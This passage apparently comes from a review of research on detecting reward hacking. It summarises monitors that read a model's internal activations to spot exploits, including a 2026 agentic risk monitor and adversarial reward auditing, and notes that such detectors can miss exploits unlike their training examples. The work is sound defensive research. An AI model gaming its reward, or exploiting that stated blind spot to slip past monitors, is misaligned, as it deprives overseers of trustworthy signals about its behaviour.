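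*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) extends this approach to agents. Its monitor combines the reward-hacking score with the model's uncertainty about its next token and with information about the current decision. The monitor estimates the risk of the next action before the agent takes it, so it avoids the one-step delay of the TD error.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, detect reward hacking from the internal activity of the reward model instead of the policy. One model searches for responses that exploit the reward model, and a second learns to recognize such responses from this activity. A detector trained in one domain also helped to suppress exploits in others.

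These monitors learn to recognize exploitation from examples, so they can still detect an exploit when its payoff is well predicted and the TD error is therefore small. But they need examples of exploits, just as the accident predictors in the simulation tests needed examples of accidents, and they could miss an exploit unlike the ones they were trained on.
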